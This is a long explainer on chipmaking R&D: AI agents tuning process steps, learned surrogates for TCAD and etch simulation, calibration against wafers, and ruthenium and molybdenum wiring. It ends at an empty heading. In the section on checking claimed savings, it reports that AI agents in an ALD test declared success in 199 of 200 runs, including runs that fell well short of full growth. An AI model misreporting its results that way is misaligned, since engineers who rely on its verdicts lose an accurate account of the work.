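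| Leeftink and colleagues | industrial laser, production wafers | inspected the cuts and broke chips to test strength | a production machine, but for cutting finished wafers |

Larger wafers also change how the time for each experiment is divided. In a full process, measurement and waiting can take longer than the step itself, and choosing experiments better reduces that time only by reducing the number of cycles.

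### How to check a claimed saving

A large improvement over a weak baseline may mean little. Li and colleagues compared VPEvolve, whose language model could adjust general settings and write rules for individual shapes, with Bayesian optimization that could adjust only general settings chosen in advance. In a later test on ten of the layouts, those rules improved the gate layer by only about 0.05 nanometres once the general settings were good. Most of the agent's lead on that layer therefore came from general settings, which suggests that the Bayesian program had a poorer choice of settings or too few trials. It had only ten trials to learn from. A stronger baseline would start from the same manuals and let an engineer choose the settings and their ranges, as in Lam's game.

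Comparisons should also match the amount of work behind each result. Leeftink and colleagues report that an engineer who refined the program's recipe raised the speed to 4.03 wafers an hour, 34% above the engineer's original result. But that recipe came from three weeks of automated search and a round of expert work, so the comparison does not show what the engineer would have achieved with three more weeks. Similarly, Yanguas-Gil notes that the agents used almost ten times fewer experiments than an earlier Gaussian-process method, but the earlier method also had to find how long to flush each gas out, so its problem was harder.

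Simulators leave out errors that nobody thought to include. Before using the real chamber, Penkov's agent wrote a mirror recipe for an emulator of the machine. The recipe used the same deposition rates from the records and ran without an alarm, but in the chamber those rates produced the 20% error. A simulator can also be too easy. The ALD simulator's growth curves have the standard textbook shape, which will have appeared in language models' training data, while a real reactor may drift or have a leaking valve.

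A study's threshold for success can be looser than what the product needs, so the two are worth comparing. VPEvolve counted any improvement of at least 0.1 nanometres as a success, even though the starting errors were around 20 nanometres, so its 100% success rate is much less informative than its average error. Penkov and colleagues accepted mirrors within 3% of the target. Their first "pass" was off by 0.155 nanometres, although they say that such mirrors need control to about 0.1. Only the second correction met that standard. In the ALD test, the agents reported success in 199 of 200 runs, including those that stopped well short of full growth, so an agent's own verdict should not replace a measurement.

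The score can also leave out part of the product. Each mirror had a ruthenium layer underneath to help it stick, and that layer was about 13 nanometres thick instead of the intended 19.7. The score covered only the repeating pairs, so this error didn't affect it. The experiments ended before the agent could test a correction.

People's decisions are the easiest part of the effort to overlook. In the mirror experiment, people chose the materials, pressure and gas flows, amended the agent's instructions seven times, changed the model and freed a valve by hand. Penkov and colleagues list who made each decision, which few other groups do. They also disclose that Penkov owns the company that sells the control software.

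In the laser experiment, experts had to decide how heavily to weight speed against strength and a clean cut, and they adjusted the weights until the scores matched their own judgement. The reported three weeks don't include this preparation. If preparing for a new product took an expert one week, the program would still save one to three weeks of expert labour, but the recipe would be ready after four weeks, no sooner than with the slowest manual effort.

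## Simulating new transistors and whole process flows

Tuning a process step is of little use if the transistor design is wrong. One pass through a complete process takes weeks or months, so chipmakers have to choose the transistor design and circuit layout before they have full sets of wafers to compare. They compare the options in simulation instead. Learned models can make these simulations thousands of times faster, but that helps only if the results match real wafers.

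### What has to be decided before wafers exist

Logic circuits need both n-type transistors, which carry current with electrons, and p-type transistors, which carry it with holes, the gaps left by missing electrons. For nanosheet transistors, engineers choose how wide to make the sheets and how many to stack. A wider or extra sheet carries more current, but it also increases the charge the gate must move each time the transistor switches.

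Engineers also choose how to arrange the two types. Ordinary nanosheet designs place them side by side with a gap between them. A forksheet adds an insulating wall so neighbouring transistors can be closer together. A complementary FET (CFET) stacks one type on top of the other. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* keeps nanosheets until a node called A10, where it adds a forksheet with the wall at the edge of each circuit cell. Neighbouring cells share this wall, so it can be thicker. imec used simulations to argue that this version is easier to make and performs better than its earlier forksheet. The roadmap switches to CFETs at the next node, A7, which *Imec reworks forksheet to ease GAA manufacturability* (van Gerven, 2025) places after 2030.

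Another choice is where to put the wires that supply power. Moving them to the back of the wafer leaves more room for signal wires on the front, but the factory then has to thin the wafer and reach the transistors from behind. Because these decisions interact, a study by imec, Huawei and Global TCAD Solutions, summarised in Semiconductor Engineering's *Gate-All-Around*, varied sheet width, sheet count, wall properties and power delivery, and compared the resulting resistance and capacitance.

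Designers build most logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that software places in rows. They measure a cell's height by the number of parallel wires, or tracks, that fit across it. A shorter cell saves area only if the wires can still reach every transistor, so process engineers and circuit designers choose the process and the layout together. This is called design-technology co-optimization (DTCO). They propose a set of design rules, draw cells that obey them, estimate the speed, power and area of a test circuit, and revise the rules.

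imec used DTCO to choose a cell for the CFET. It puts two rows of stacked transistors in one cell, with a shared vertical connection between them. According to eeNews Europe's *imec shows double row CFET standard cell for A7 process node* (2024), this reduces the height from 4 tracks to 3.5 compared with a single-row CFET. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* calls it the best compromise between area and ease of manufacture at A7.

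Repeating the layout for every set of rules takes a lot of computing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Machine Learning Tools Help Bridge Design-To-Manufacturing Gap* reports that Samsung needed about 1,200 processor hours to evaluate 50 design conditions for one small block. Samsung then trained a model to meet the power and speed targets first and applied the proposed rules afterwards, which cut this to 90 hours. Engineers also have few real designs to test the rules on early in development. A group at IBM used machine learning to generate artificial layouts that obey the proposed rules but need not work as circuits. Engineers can simulate these layouts or print them on wafers to find the shapes most likely to cause defects.

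### The chain of models

Predicting a chip's behaviour from tool settings takes several models, each of which uses results from the one before.

| Model | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | chamber design, gas flows, power, pressure, temperature | the ions and molecules that reach each part of the wafer |
| Feature profile | those particles, the mask, reaction rates | the shape of one trench or film |
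| Virtual fabrication | the layout and the effect of each process step | a three-dimensional model of the finished structure |
| TCAD device simulation | that structure, its materials and the applied voltages | current, leakage and capacitance |
| Circuit | simplified transistor formulas, the layout, wire resistance and capacitance | speed, power and area |

Virtual fabrication applies each step's expected effect, such as removing 20 nanometres of oxide and leaving slightly sloping walls, to the model that the previous steps produced. It can cover hundreds of steps because it doesn't usually simulate the plasma or the chemistry.

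TCAD (technology computer-aided design) covers physics-based simulation of both how transistors are made and how they behave. Device simulation divides the transistor into a mesh of small cells. At every point, it solves for the electric potential ψ and for a second quantity, Φ, whose slope drives the electron current. The two determine how many electrons are present:

electron density = N × exp((ψ − Φ) / V_T)

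N is a constant of the material, and V_T is about 0.026 volts at room temperature. The program adjusts ψ and Φ until the charges produce the right electric field and the current entering each cell equals the current leaving it. Engineers then fit a compact model, which is a short set of formulas, to the results because a circuit simulator cannot solve a mesh for every transistor.

Because electron density depends exponentially on ψ − Φ, an error of 0.06 volts in that difference changes the density tenfold. A small error in the predicted thickness of an insulator can therefore become a large error in leakage further along the chain.

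Errors in different models can also cancel out. For example, if the profile model makes the gate too long, an engineer might raise the electrons' mobility in the device model until the current matches a measurement. The simulation then fits that transistor, but only because of the two errors, and it will mispredict one with a different gate. Wong (2026), in *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery*, notes that many different transistor structures can produce the same current–voltage curve, so matching the curve does not prove the simulated structure is right.

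### From one cell to a whole chip

A transistor design that looks worse in a single cell can still make a better chip. In *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies*, Benkhelifa, Mayr and colleagues (2026) compared CFETs at A7 with nanosheets at A10. They fitted one TCAD transistor model to published measurements and used it for both technologies. They then generated 75 standard cells, calculated the resistance and capacitance of each in three dimensions, and laid out a small AI accelerator.

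The average CFET cell was 6.1% slower than its nanosheet counterpart, because its tightly packed vertical connections added resistance and capacitance. On the complete chip, however, the smaller CFET cells shortened the total wiring by 12%, and at 0.8 volts the CFET version ran at 0.88 gigahertz, compared with 0.68 for the nanosheet version.

Much of this result follows from the assumptions. The CFET cells are 3.5 tracks of 18 nanometres high and the nanosheet cells 4 tracks of 20, with gates 44 and 46 nanometres apart:

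(3.5 × 18 × 44) ÷ (4 × 20 × 46) = 0.753

That is the reported area saving of 24.7%. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* gives a figure of 5.5 tracks for A10. If the nanosheet cells had that many tracks, the same calculation would give a saving of 45%. Benkhelifa and colleagues also assumed that the insulator around the lowest wires would have a dielectric constant of 2.375 at A7, compared with 2.95 at A10, so part of the speed gain probably comes from an insulator that has yet to be developed.

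The reported power saving depends heavily on the operating point. At about 0.7 gigahertz, the CFET chip needed 0.56 volts and the nanosheet chip 1.0, so the CFET chip used 68% less power. But the nanosheet chip reached 0.68 gigahertz at 0.8 volts, using about half as much power as at 1.0 volts. Compared with the nanosheet chip at 0.8 volts, the CFET chip would save only about 40%.

Because both technologies use the same transistor, an error in the transistor model affects both and partly cancels out in the comparison. But the comparison therefore cannot show whether stacking makes the transistors themselves worse.

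### How much surrogates speed up the chain

In 2025 Lam Research compared the cost of testing one recipe in different ways. A real experiment costs about $1,000 and takes half a day. A simulation costs $0.11 and takes 8 minutes, and an emulator trained on simulations takes about 0.001 seconds. The price of one experiment would pay for about 9,000 simulations, but running them one after another would take 50 days. Once trained, the emulator could test the same number of recipes in 9 seconds. If training required 1,000 simulations, they would cost $110 and take five to six days to run one after another.

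Faster hardware also speeds up these simulations, as it did for DFT. NVIDIA reports that Applied Materials' Ginestra, which predicts device behaviour from a material's properties and defects, runs up to 10 times as fast with a new equation solver on NVIDIA processors. Applied's simulations of surface shapes, on its ACE+ platform, run up to 35 times as fast, so work that took days can finish the same day. These are best-case speedups, and they do not measure how well the simulations match results on real wafers.

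Learned surrogates have much larger reported speedups. In *Mesh-Native Physics-Informed Graph Surrogates for TCAD-in-the-Loop Design Space Exploration*, Popryho, Sadeghi and Partin-Vaisband (2026) trained one to replace TCAD for gallium nitride power transistors. These transistors have several fins and handle higher voltages than logic transistors, but TCAD solves the same kind of equations for both.

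Their training set contained 200 designs with one to five fins, each simulated at up to nine voltage settings. They chose 147 designs at random, and a program selected the other 53, favouring designs for which five copies of the network gave different predictions. The network uses the simulator's mesh, passes information between neighbouring points and predicts ψ and Φ at each one, so it can also process a larger transistor with more points. Training penalised predictions that differed from TCAD or that had current appearing or disappearing inside the device.

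To see whether the current penalty helped, the group trained a second network without it and tested both on 39 unseen designs with up to eight fins. The table gives the median errors against TCAD.

| Predicted quantity | With current penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum current, 1–5 fins | 14% | 7% |
| Resistance when on, 1–5 fins | 16% | 24% |
| Response of current to gate voltage, 1–5 fins | 14% | 68% |
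| Maximum current, 6 fins | 38% | 53% |
| Maximum current, 8 fins (one design) | 4% | about 300% |

The penalty made one prediction worse inside the training range but prevented the worst failures outside it. Without the penalty, the network also produced no usable threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. With the penalty, the error in threshold voltage was 0.14 to 0.29 volts, which would be far too large for a logic chip running at 0.8 volts. The average error in ψ and Φ was at least 0.16 volts, enough to change the electron density by a factor of nearly 500. Popryho and colleagues explain that errors in regions carrying little current inflate this average, so the predictions of current are less affected.

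TCAD took 19 minutes to simulate a device with two fins and more than 7.5 hours for one with 38. The network took 0.065 and 1.7 seconds, respectively, and the group puts the speedup at 16,000 to 41,000 times. But that range excludes the time needed to build a mesh, which is about 30 seconds for a new design. Including that time in both totals reduces the speedup for two fins to about 39 times.

The training runs also take time, and Wong criticises studies that leave them out when reporting a reduction from days to less than a second. Popryho and colleagues simulated 313 designs for training and validation, at roughly 20 to 60 minutes each, and trained five networks for eight hours each. At 40 minutes per simulation, the total is about 250 hours of computing, so the surrogate would save time only after about 370 new designs. A team that only needs a ranking could benefit sooner, because with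 about 25 training designs the network already ranked designs by maximum current in almost the same order as TCAD.

Another published speedup is based on unequal amounts of work. In *EPreNet*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 734 simulated etches of silicon dioxide and tested it on 184 others. They compare the 1,300 seconds needed to simulate all 20 images of an etch with the 0.039 seconds the network needs to predict one image. The network also needs the first ten images as input, so the simulator still has to run half the etch. If the simulator's computing time is spread evenly across the etch, the whole prediction is only about twice as fast as a full simulation.

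Starting from a single image would save much more time, but it raised the error in the angle of the trench walls from 1.4° to 3.0°. The network was also less accurate on unfamiliar trenches. With all ten input images, the angle error averaged 7.1° for new starting widths, although Lu and colleagues say the measurement itself is unstable for the narrowest trenches. On microscope images from two real etches, the errors were 6.0° and 8.7°.

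*Physics-informed AI Accelerated Retention Analysis of Ferroelectric Vertical NAND* (2026) reports using a surrogate to cut the time for a set of simulations of how long memory cells keep their data from 60 hours to about 10 seconds. That figure also covers only running the finished surrogate.

### Matching a simulator to real wafers

Engineers calibrate a simulator by adjusting numbers they can't read from the tool, such as how many ions reach the bottom of a trench, until the simulation agrees with measurements. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Applying Machine Learning To Accelerate TCAD Calibration*, which promotes Synopsys software, manual calibration takes one to two weeks of repeated simulation. Running the simulations to train a surrogate model takes up to a day, after which each adjustment takes milliseconds. This saves engineers time, but they still need wafers to calibrate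 against.

A model trained only on clean simulations can fail on real measurements. Wong describes one that inferred the properties of gallium oxide diodes from their current–voltage curves. It was highly accurate on simulated curves but predicted absurd values from measured ones, such as layers metres thick, because the measurements contained noise and effects of defects that the simulations had left out. Adding noise to the training data helped. So did using an autoencoder, a network that compresses each curve into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, which forces it to keep the main features and drop the rest.

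A later version learned from 5,900 simulated curves how seven parameters affect a diode. Six are settings of the diode's mobility model, and the seventh is the work function of its metal contact, which is the energy needed to pull an electron out of the metal. The version then calibrated the simulator to 66 measured curves about as well as Wong had done by hand in tens of hours, though the group first had to add a rule that the minimum mobility could not exceed the maximum. Seven parameters is the most Wong's group has tried, and its models get worse as the number of parameters rises.

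In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (October 2026), Jia, Shah and colleagues calibrated an etch simulator with very few measurements. The Bosch process cuts deep trenches in silicon by alternating between etching and coating the walls with a protective polymer. Measuring a trench requires an electron-microscope image of its cross-section. The group had 20 such images for its first recipe. It used 12 to calibrate the open-source simulator ViennaPS and kept the other eight for testing.

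The group adjusted the flows of ions and neutral molecules in four stages of the process, eight numbers in all. New values came from random changes, from a language model given the current errors and some rules about etching, and from a surrogate model trained on earlier simulations. They ran every candidate through the real simulator before accepting it. After ten rounds, the combined error was 1.86 with random changes alone and 0.40 with all three sources, on a scale where 1 corresponds to 10% in depth and 2° in wall angle.

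On the eight test trenches, calibration cut the average depth error from 85% to 2.5% and the angle error from 6.1° to 0.85°. For a second recipe, which needed its own calibration, the depth error fell from 82% to 0.8%. But the first recipe's test trenches closely resembled the other 12, so simple methods would also have worked. Fitting a straight line to the 12 known depths separately for each number of etch cycles predicts the other eight with an average error of about 1.7%. Assuming every wall is vertical gives an angle error of 0.66°. The calibrated simulator did no better than these rules, so its usefulness depends on how well it predicts results under conditions less like those used for calibration. The trenches were also 7 to 47 micrometres deep, about a thousand times the size of features in a transistor.

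Adding images reduced the error most when there were very few. In repeated tests on the first recipe, the average depth error was 4.3 micrometres with six images, 0.59 with ten, and 0.51 with fourteen.

### A simulated yield of 87.2%

Lam Research has used virtual fabrication to optimise a whole gate-all-around process. In *Accelerating GAA Logic Yield Optimization With Digital Twins*, published in Semiconductor Engineering, it reports raising the pass ratio from 1.6% to 87.2%. Both figures describe simulated structures, not yield measured on finished chips.

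Lam's model covers the process from the first fins to the metal wiring, and Lam calibrated it with measurements from real wafers during production. Engineers defined more than ten kinds of fault, such as leftover material or a short circuit between the gate and its neighbouring terminals. The program varied the process settings at random around their starting values, built many virtual structures and searched each one for these faults. A machine-learning optimizer then chose new target dimensions to reduce all the faults together.

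Shorts between the gate metal and the source or drain, the terminals at the ends of the channel, fell from about 80% of structures to almost none. Shorts between neighbouring n-type and p-type regions fell from about 69% to 4%. If all the faults were independent, these two reductions alone would have raised the pass ratio to about 25%. The optimizer must therefore have reduced several other faults, which is difficult because a change that fixes one fault can cause another.

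The improvement looks larger than it might be in practice because the starting process had a fault in 80% of structures. Engineers would see such a fault on the first test wafers and correct it without an optimizer. A fair test would give engineers and the optimizer the same target on the same virtual process and compare how much each spent to reach it, as Lam did in its etching game.

The pass ratio also does not measure the share of chips that would work. A chip contains billions of transistors, far more than any simulated structure. If a chip had only 100 such structures, each with an independent 87.2% chance of passing, about one chip in a million would work. If all the structures on a chip passed or failed together, 87.2% of chips would work. The actual share depends on how much of the variation is common to the whole chip.

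The listed failures are mainly faults of shape, so a structure can avoid them all and still make a slow transistor. One of Lam's changes was to grow smaller source and drain regions so that neighbours would not touch. Smaller regions can have higher resistance, which a device simulation would need to check. Lam reported no wafers made with the new targets, so for now they are promising experiments to try.

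### When there are no wafers to calibrate on

The main objection to simulating a new process is that there are no wafers of a new material to calibrate the model on. Even for silicon, which engineers have etched for decades, ViennaPS was wrong by more than 80% before calibration. For a new wiring metal or insulator, nobody may have measured how fast it etches or how many defects form where it touches adjacent materials. DFT and machine-learned potentials can estimate some of these values, but their errors then carry into every later model, including any surrogate trained on the simulator.

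The usual defense of imprecise models is that they can still narrow the choice of experiments. Semiconductor Engineering's article on calibration describes how engineers use TCAD to predict trends and discard options before wafers exist, then calibrate it once the first wafers arrive.

Suppose that 5 of 100 possible process flows would work, and that a rough simulation accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. That leaves 4 good flows and 19 bad ones. A team trying flows at random would need about 17 trials on average to find a good one in the full set, but only about 5 in the reduced set. However, the simulation also rejects one good flow, possibly the best.

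Simulation can guide a choice between options only if the model's errors do not make the wrong ones look better. An error in a new material's properties affects every design that uses it, so it may not change the ranking of two sheet widths made of that material. But the error can reverse a comparison between the new material and an old one, because it affects only one side. Simulation is therefore safer for choosing dimensions within a material system than for choosing between systems.

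The first wafers can improve a model quickly. The Bosch simulator improved when it was given ten images instead of six, but those images were of a single etch. A model of a whole CFET process needs wafers that have gone through hundreds of steps, and even then it can detect only the kinds of failure that engineers have included. If a new metal reacts with a film deposited 50 steps later and the model doesn't include that reaction, the simulated structure will show no defect.

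## Putting a new material into a full process

Engineers have to test a new material on real wafers, with all the other films and process steps used to make the chip, to find the faults that a simulation leaves out. Testing ruthenium, the leading candidate to replace copper, in this way has taken longer than choosing it did.

### How a good film can fail in a chip

Factories make copper wires by the damascene method. They etch trenches in an insulator, coat them with the barrier and liner, fill them with copper and polish off the excess. With ruthenium, factories can reverse the order, as they once did with aluminium. They deposit a flat sheet of metal, etch away everything except the wires and fill the gaps with insulator. imec's *The promise of semi-damascene for future interconnects* describes a mixture of the two methods. The factory etches holes in the insulator down to the wires below.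 It then deposits enough ruthenium to fill the holes, forming connections called vias, and to leave a sheet on top, which it etches into the next level's wires.

A film that measured well on a blank wafer can fail at any of these steps, for example by not sticking. Ruthenium needs no barrier, but imec got the lowest resistance when it put 1 nanometre of titanium nitride under the ruthenium to improve adhesion. Because that layer lies under the wire, it takes up height but not width.

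The etch that cuts the metal sheet into wires also attacks their side walls, and a wire breaks if it loses too much metal. The damage is worst in tall, narrow wires. imec reduced it by placing a layer of titanium nitride or tungsten, less than a nanometre thick, between two layers of ruthenium. A search that ranks metals by conductivity would never find this structure, because the problem appears only during etching.

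Etching the metal removes the need to polish it, which makes the height of the wires easier to control. But the factory still has to polish the insulator that fills the gaps between them. imec's list of its papers for a June meeting, *IEEE International Interconnect Technology Conference (IITC) 2026* (2026), includes one on polishing problems in ruthenium wiring.

Heat limits depend on where in the process flow the metal is added. imec (2018) found that baking ruthenium lines at high temperature significantly lowered their resistivity. The lines were power rails buried in the insulation around the transistors, where the metal has to withstand high temperatures anyway. Wires above finished transistors can't be baked that hot, so a resistivity measured after a hot bake is a poor guide to theirs.

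A new metal can also damage what is already on the wafer. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, describe several cases from a December 2025 conference. Engineers want to leave air between ruthenium wires, because air has the lowest dielectric constant, but a via hole etched slightly too wide can break into the air gap below. Deposited molybdenum has uneven internal stress, which can warp or crack the wafer. To avoid contamination, Samsung chose a way of depositing molybdenum without fluorine, because fluorine can harm nearby insulators.

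The same metal can give different wires depending on how the factory deposits it. Samsung grew ruthenium by ALD so that 99% of the film had the same crystal orientation, which lowered the resistance of very fine lines by 46%. imec, which had to etch its film into tall wires, got fewer defects with sputtered ruthenium. imec also found that in films of a compound of nickel and aluminium, the proportions of the two elements vary from place to place, which changes the resistivity. The calculations used to shortlist such compounds assumed that every atom was in its proper position.

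### How long a learning cycle takes

Factories state their speed in days per mask layer. A mask layer is one round of lithography together with the deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement that go with it, so:

cycle time = number of mask layers × days per mask layer

In 2017, Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* reported that factories took an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer, and that the best took 0.8. It projected that a 5nm process would need about 100 layers without EUV. With EUV, TSMC's N5 needs 81, according to TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC*. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* describes a chart in which N5 has 1.35 times as many masks as N16. This is consistent with the count of 81, since dividing 81 by 1.35 gives 60, the number Semiconductor Engineering reports for N16's generation. A 2nm process probably needs more than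 81 layers, so the table below also shows 100.

Some lots (batches of up to 25 wafers) get priority. ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2007), part of a roadmap the chip industry used to publish, set targets for two classes of priority lots. "Hot" lots, about 5% of the total, go ahead of others in the queue. "Super-hot" lots, about 1%, have around five wafers each, and the factory holds tools idle so that these lots never wait. The table uses the 2007 targets for both. The targets for 2022 were only slightly lower for super-hot lots and about 30% lower for hot ones.

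| Lot | Days per layer | Short loop, 5 layers | Full flow, 81 layers | Full flow, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1–1.5 | 5–8 days | 12–17 weeks | 14–21 weeks |
| Hot | 0.55 | 3 days | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Super-hot | 0.32 | 2 days | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |

A short loop is a test that runs only part of the flow. Five layers is an assumed size, roughly enough for two levels of wires and the vias between them.

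Published totals agree fairly well with the table. SemiAnalysis gives about three months for N5, or 1.1 days per layer, and a much longer time for N3. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) cites 120 days as typical for a 2nm process. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* gives four to six months for N2, but that includes packaging.

Most of this time is waiting. In an ITRS example, a factory takes 1.6 days per layer, of which processing takes only 0.5. The rest accumulates because factories keep expensive tools busy, so queues form. Wafers also wait for the others in their lot. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a scanner may take one minute per wafer, but 45 minutes can pass before a robot can take the whole lot away.

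A company can therefore shorten its learning cycles by leaving tools idle, but this costs money. It can also give its experiments priority, and INFICON's *New Metric* mentions research lots among those that factories commonly treat as "hot", or high-priority. But other lots then wait longer. In one of INFICON's examples, two hot lots arrive at a group of scanners where about 25 lots are already in line. Each of the 25 is delayed by 1.3 hours at that single step, about 32 hours in total. If every development lot were hot, priority would make little difference.

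Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, wants to reduce waiting by processing wafers one at a time at every step. According to van Gerven, it promises to make a 2nm wafer in 50 days, compared with the usual 120, and a hot lot (a batch given priority) in 15 days, compared with four or five weeks for a super-hot lot elsewhere. These are still targets, since Rapidus plans mass production for 2027. The saving also depends on the baseline used. Ishimaru, in an abstract on the same approach, says a wafer now takes nearly six months to make.

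These times limit how often engineers can act on results. If they need a week after each lot to measure it and decide what to change, a 2.5-year development stage fits seven to ten normal full-flow cycles in a row, or about 17 with hot lots. Many lots run in parallel, so the number of experiments is far larger, but an experiment that depends on another's result has to wait for it. An algorithm that makes two successive cycles unnecessary would save 25 to 37 weeks with normal lots and about 15 with hot lots.

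### What each kind of lot can show

A short loop builds only the part that engineers want to study. In one of its papers for the June 2026 meeting, imec uses a short loop to measure the resistance where a metal touches silicon. For a new wiring metal, a short loop can show within days whether the film sticks, whether wires made from it break and how much current leaks between them. This loop leaves out the transistors and the layers that normally go on top of the wires, so it can't show whether the metal harms the transistors or whether the wires survive when those layers are added.

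Engineers can also start or stop partway through the process. Converge Digest (2025) reports that Rapidus had results from 2nm transistors 12 days after starting its first lot, far less time than a full set of wiring normally takes. EmbeddedRelated explains that some manufacturers store partly processed wafers and finish them when they know which product they need. A development team could also store wafers that already have transistors, then test several wiring metals on them without waiting for the first half of the process each time.

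Running the full process is the only way to tell whether circuits work with the new material. A priority lot finishes soonest, but it differs from normal production in ways that can hide a fault. ITRS notes that factories take fewer measurements on super-hot priority lots. Wafers in these lots also spend much less time waiting between steps. A metal that slowly oxidises while wafers wait might do well in a super-hot lot but badly in a normal one.

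Even a normal full-flow lot has only 25 wafers. If a fault affects one wafer in 1,000, the chance of seeing it in one lot is about 2.5%. TechInsights quotes an account of a new insulator that passed every reliability test in research and development but then failed in volume production. The engineers worked through Christmas and New Year to put the old insulator back. IBM also had to give up a new insulator, SiLK, and return to an older deposition method.

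### Waiting for the measurement

After a process step, engineers often check the cross-section of a trench or wire by cutting a thin slice from the wafer, imaging it with a transmission electron microscope and measuring the dimensions in the images. *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024) gives Lam Research's estimates of how long this takes for tall, narrow structures. The etch or deposition takes half an hour, the electron microscopy 12 to 120 hours and the image processing 1 to 24 hours. One cycle on a single step therefore takes 13.5 to 144.5 hours, and the etch or deposition accounts for less than 4% of that time.

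Machine learning can help in two ways, which save very different amounts of time. A model that measures the pictures automatically can replace the image processing. Even if the model took no time, the cycle would shorten by only 7% in the fastest case and 17% in the slowest, because someone still has to prepare the slice and run the microscope. To save more, the factory has to avoid the microscope. It can shine light on the wafer and use a model trained on earlier microscope pictures to infer the shape of the structures from the reflected light. This also leaves the wafer intact, so it can go on to the next step.

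Gottscho's slides claim a 100-fold reduction in cycle time from real-time measurement. The half hour of processing sets a limit on this:

largest possible speedup = total time ÷ processing time

The speedup is 27 times in the fastest case (13.5 ÷ 0.5) and 289 times in the slowest. If the new measurement took an hour, the speedups would be 9 and 96 times. The claim is therefore realistic only where microscopy now takes several days.

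The benefit shrinks further as the rest of the cycle gets longer. For the three-day hot short loop in the table, cutting the measurement to an hour would shorten the cycle by 15% to 68%. For a full-flow lot that takes 17 weeks, one measurement at the end takes less than 5% of the total time. Faster measurement helps most in tuning single steps and small modules. It helps least at the start of work on a new material, when nobody has the microscope pictures to train the model. A model trained on light reflected from copper wires can't be trusted on ruthenium until someone has cut up enough ruthenium wires to check it.

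### Ruthenium from first study to planned use

News that a chipmaker uses ruthenium may refer to the liner inside a copper wire, a thin film of ruthenium and cobalt that helps copper fill the trench. The copper still carries the current, and the factory can keep its copper process. Semiconductor Engineering reports that Samsung developed such a liner for its 3nm node and found 87% fewer voids and 14% better line resistance. Making the whole wire from ruthenium is a much larger change and has a longer history.

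| Date | Ruthenium as the conductor |
|---|---|
| by mid-2013 | imec begins systematic study |
| 2017 | imec files its first patent on semi-damascene |
| July 2018 | wires 12 nm wide with a resistance below 500 Ω per micrometre |
| 2020 | imec presents semi-damascene to the industry |
| 2022 | wires six times as tall as they are wide; two connected levels at 18 nm pitch |
| June 2025 | two levels at 18 nm pitch, tall wires, about 240 Ω per micrometre |
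| December 2025 | two levels at 16 nm pitch |
| A10 or A7 node | first use in production, as imec plans it |

Zsolt Tokei, an imec fellow, said in July 2018 that the centre had been studying ruthenium for more than five years, so the work began before mid-2013. Pitch is the distance from one wire to the next, so at an 18-nanometre pitch each wire is about 9 nanometres wide. Semiconductor Digest (2022) reported that the taller wires of 2022 cut resistance by about 40% without taking more area.

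The resistance of these wires was fairly easy to predict. The formula used earlier to compare copper with ruthenium gives about 270 ohms per micrometre for a wire 9 nanometres wide and 54 nanometres tall. *Two-metal-level semi-damascene interconnect with variable width bottom metal* (2025) reports a measured average of about 240 ohms per micrometre. The calculation takes seconds and came within 15% of the measured value, although it ignores grain boundaries and assumes that the wires are exactly half the pitch wide.

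The same work also measured leakage and reliability, which the formula leaves out. At a pitch of 18 nanometres, only 30% of the test structures with the tallest wires met the limit for leakage between neighbouring wires, as did 50% of those with wires four times as tall as they are wide. Increasing the pitch by two nanometres, to 20, raised these shares to more than 70% and 90%. The vias did better, with no failures after 135 hours of high current at 330 °C in an early version of the lifetime tests that a finished process must pass.

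Wong and colleagues report that imec achieved a yield above 80% at 16 nanometres by the end of 2025. This figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because yield depends on the structure and on what counts as a fault. imec's papers for June 2026 cover etching, polishing, the spread of defects, the lifetime of the insulator and the join between a ruthenium level and a copper one, many of them at 18 nanometres. Research centres in 2026 are therefore still solving the problems with ruthenium wires one module at a time. imec had already judged in October 2024 that its first two versions, with a single level of etched ruthenium, were ready for chipmakers to start developing.

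Sources differ on when chipmakers will adopt ruthenium. Semiconductor Engineering says it could come as soon as the 14-ångström node. imec plans to use it at the A10 or A7 node, when the tightest wires reach a pitch of 18 nanometres. A7 is not due until after 2030. Moving the power wires to the back of the wafer could delay the need for ruthenium by about one node.

### Why molybdenum moved faster in flash memory

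Molybdenum is replacing tungsten in flash memory, where cells sit in tall vertical columns and horizontal metal layers called word lines act as their gates. Samsung had used tungsten for these layers for several generations. At the December 2025 conference, it presented molybdenum as an improvement to its existing 286-layer product. Wong and colleagues report that contact resistance fell by 40%, reading became more than 30% faster and failures in lifetime tests dropped by 94%.

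Molybdenum was still hard to introduce because it oxidises easily and its ALD chemistry is less mature than tungsten's. Samsung solved part of the problem by growing a thin layer of molybdenum nitride, converting it to pure molybdenum and then growing the rest of the metal on top. This leaves no liner to take up space.

Replacing tungsten with molybdenum was easier than replacing copper, probably for two reasons. Molybdenum fills the same spaces tungsten did, so the factory changes how it deposits the metal but keeps the device's shape. The gain was also large and immediate, because the small current in a flash cell has to pass through more than 300 cells in series.

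Molybdenum could also replace tungsten in logic chips, in the contacts that connect transistors to the wiring. Kaihan Ashtiani of Lam Research, which sells the deposition tools, told Semiconductor Engineering that nearly all major chipmakers were at some stage of qualifying molybdenum for flash, working memory or logic. "Some stage" could mean anything from a first trial to final approval. By 2026 molybdenum had reached an existing product design in flash, but the public evidence for logic shows only qualification work.

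### Tools, gases and suppliers

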